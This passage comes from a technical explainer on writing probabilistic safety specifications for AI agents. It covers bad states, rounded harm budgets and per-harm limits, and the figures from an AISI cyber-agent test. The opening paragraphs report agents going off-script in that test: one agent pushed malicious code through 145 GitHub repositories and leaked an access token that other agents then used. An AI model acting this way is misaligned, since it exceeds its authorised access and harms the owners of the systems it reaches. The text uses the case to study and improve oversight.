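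*When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, Chaos Labs' summary of the technical report, says that in a second run Mythos 5 created 145 code repositories on GitHub, and that malicious data from them ran in at least 53 of GitHub's isolated containers. The count of 19 doesn't show the scale of this run because it depends on how investigators group an agent's actions.

The runs were not independent either, because the same agent published an access token that agents in other runs, including GPT-5.6 Sol, found and used. If the runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share would be about 4% to 15%. This interval is too narrow because an agent in one run can make misconduct in the next more likely. AISI also found that some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, and says it can't yet tell how likely such misconduct is in other conditions.

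The result also depends on which state counts as bad. AISI found no real-world harm from the runs, and a human maintainer refused the malicious code. If the bad state were "malicious code enters a public project", 0 of the 122 runs would have reached it. Even if the runs were independent, this would show with 95% confidence only that the probability is at most 2.4%. A test report meant to support a safety specification should therefore give the share of runs that reached each of several bad states of increasing severity, and describe the worst run in full.

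### Combining bad states with a rounded budget

A mixed specification uses bad states for irreversible events and a coarsely rounded budget for harms that add up. For a company's support agent, it could contain these limits:

- The probability of destroying the production database is at most 10⁻⁶ per run.
- The probability of connecting to a system outside the authorised scope is at most 10⁻⁵ per run.
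- The probability of paying more than 5,000 dollars in refunds is at most 10⁻³ per run, and of paying more than 50,000 dollars at most 10⁻⁵.

If a run has at most 200 steps and the designer accepts a 10% error in the budget, the designer can round refunds up to multiples of 2.50 dollars for the lower threshold and 25 dollars for the higher one. Each threshold then has about 2,000 levels, so a model with 1,000 states grows to about two million. Greater precision would add little, since the model's transition probabilities are usually uncertain by much more than 10%.

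Each harm needs its own probability limit. If the specification only set a combined limit of 10⁻³, an agent could destroy the database in one run out of 1,000 and still comply. With separate limits of 10⁻⁶ for destroying the database and 10⁻³ for going over 5,000 dollars, the chance that any of 10,000 runs destroys the database is at most 1%, and on average at most ten of them go over 5,000 dollars.

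If the company proves that every policy satisfies each limit, all the limits hold at once, and it never has to model the harms together. Finding a good policy is harder, because avoiding one harm can increase another, as when the refund agent chooses between verifying claims and sending goodwill money. To balance two such limits, the designer needs a model that includes both the bad states and the running total.

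Irreversible and additive harms overlap. A leaked e-mail address can't be made private again, but a company may accept a few such leaks. A better test than reversibility is whether a single event is unacceptable. If it is, the specification should treat it as a bad state, and if not, it should assign the event a cost. Reversibility then affects the size of that cost, since a payment the company can usually recover costs it less than one it can't.

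The specification also has to state what happens when the budget runs out. In Mohammadi's simulation, a burst of orders used up the budget, and ordinary work then stopped until the next period. When a person could approve up to 50 further orders per period, 93% of the later work went ahead, but this added 75,000 dollars of exposure on top of the 250,000 limit. The system recorded these approvals in a separate allowance, so they didn't raise the agents' own budget.
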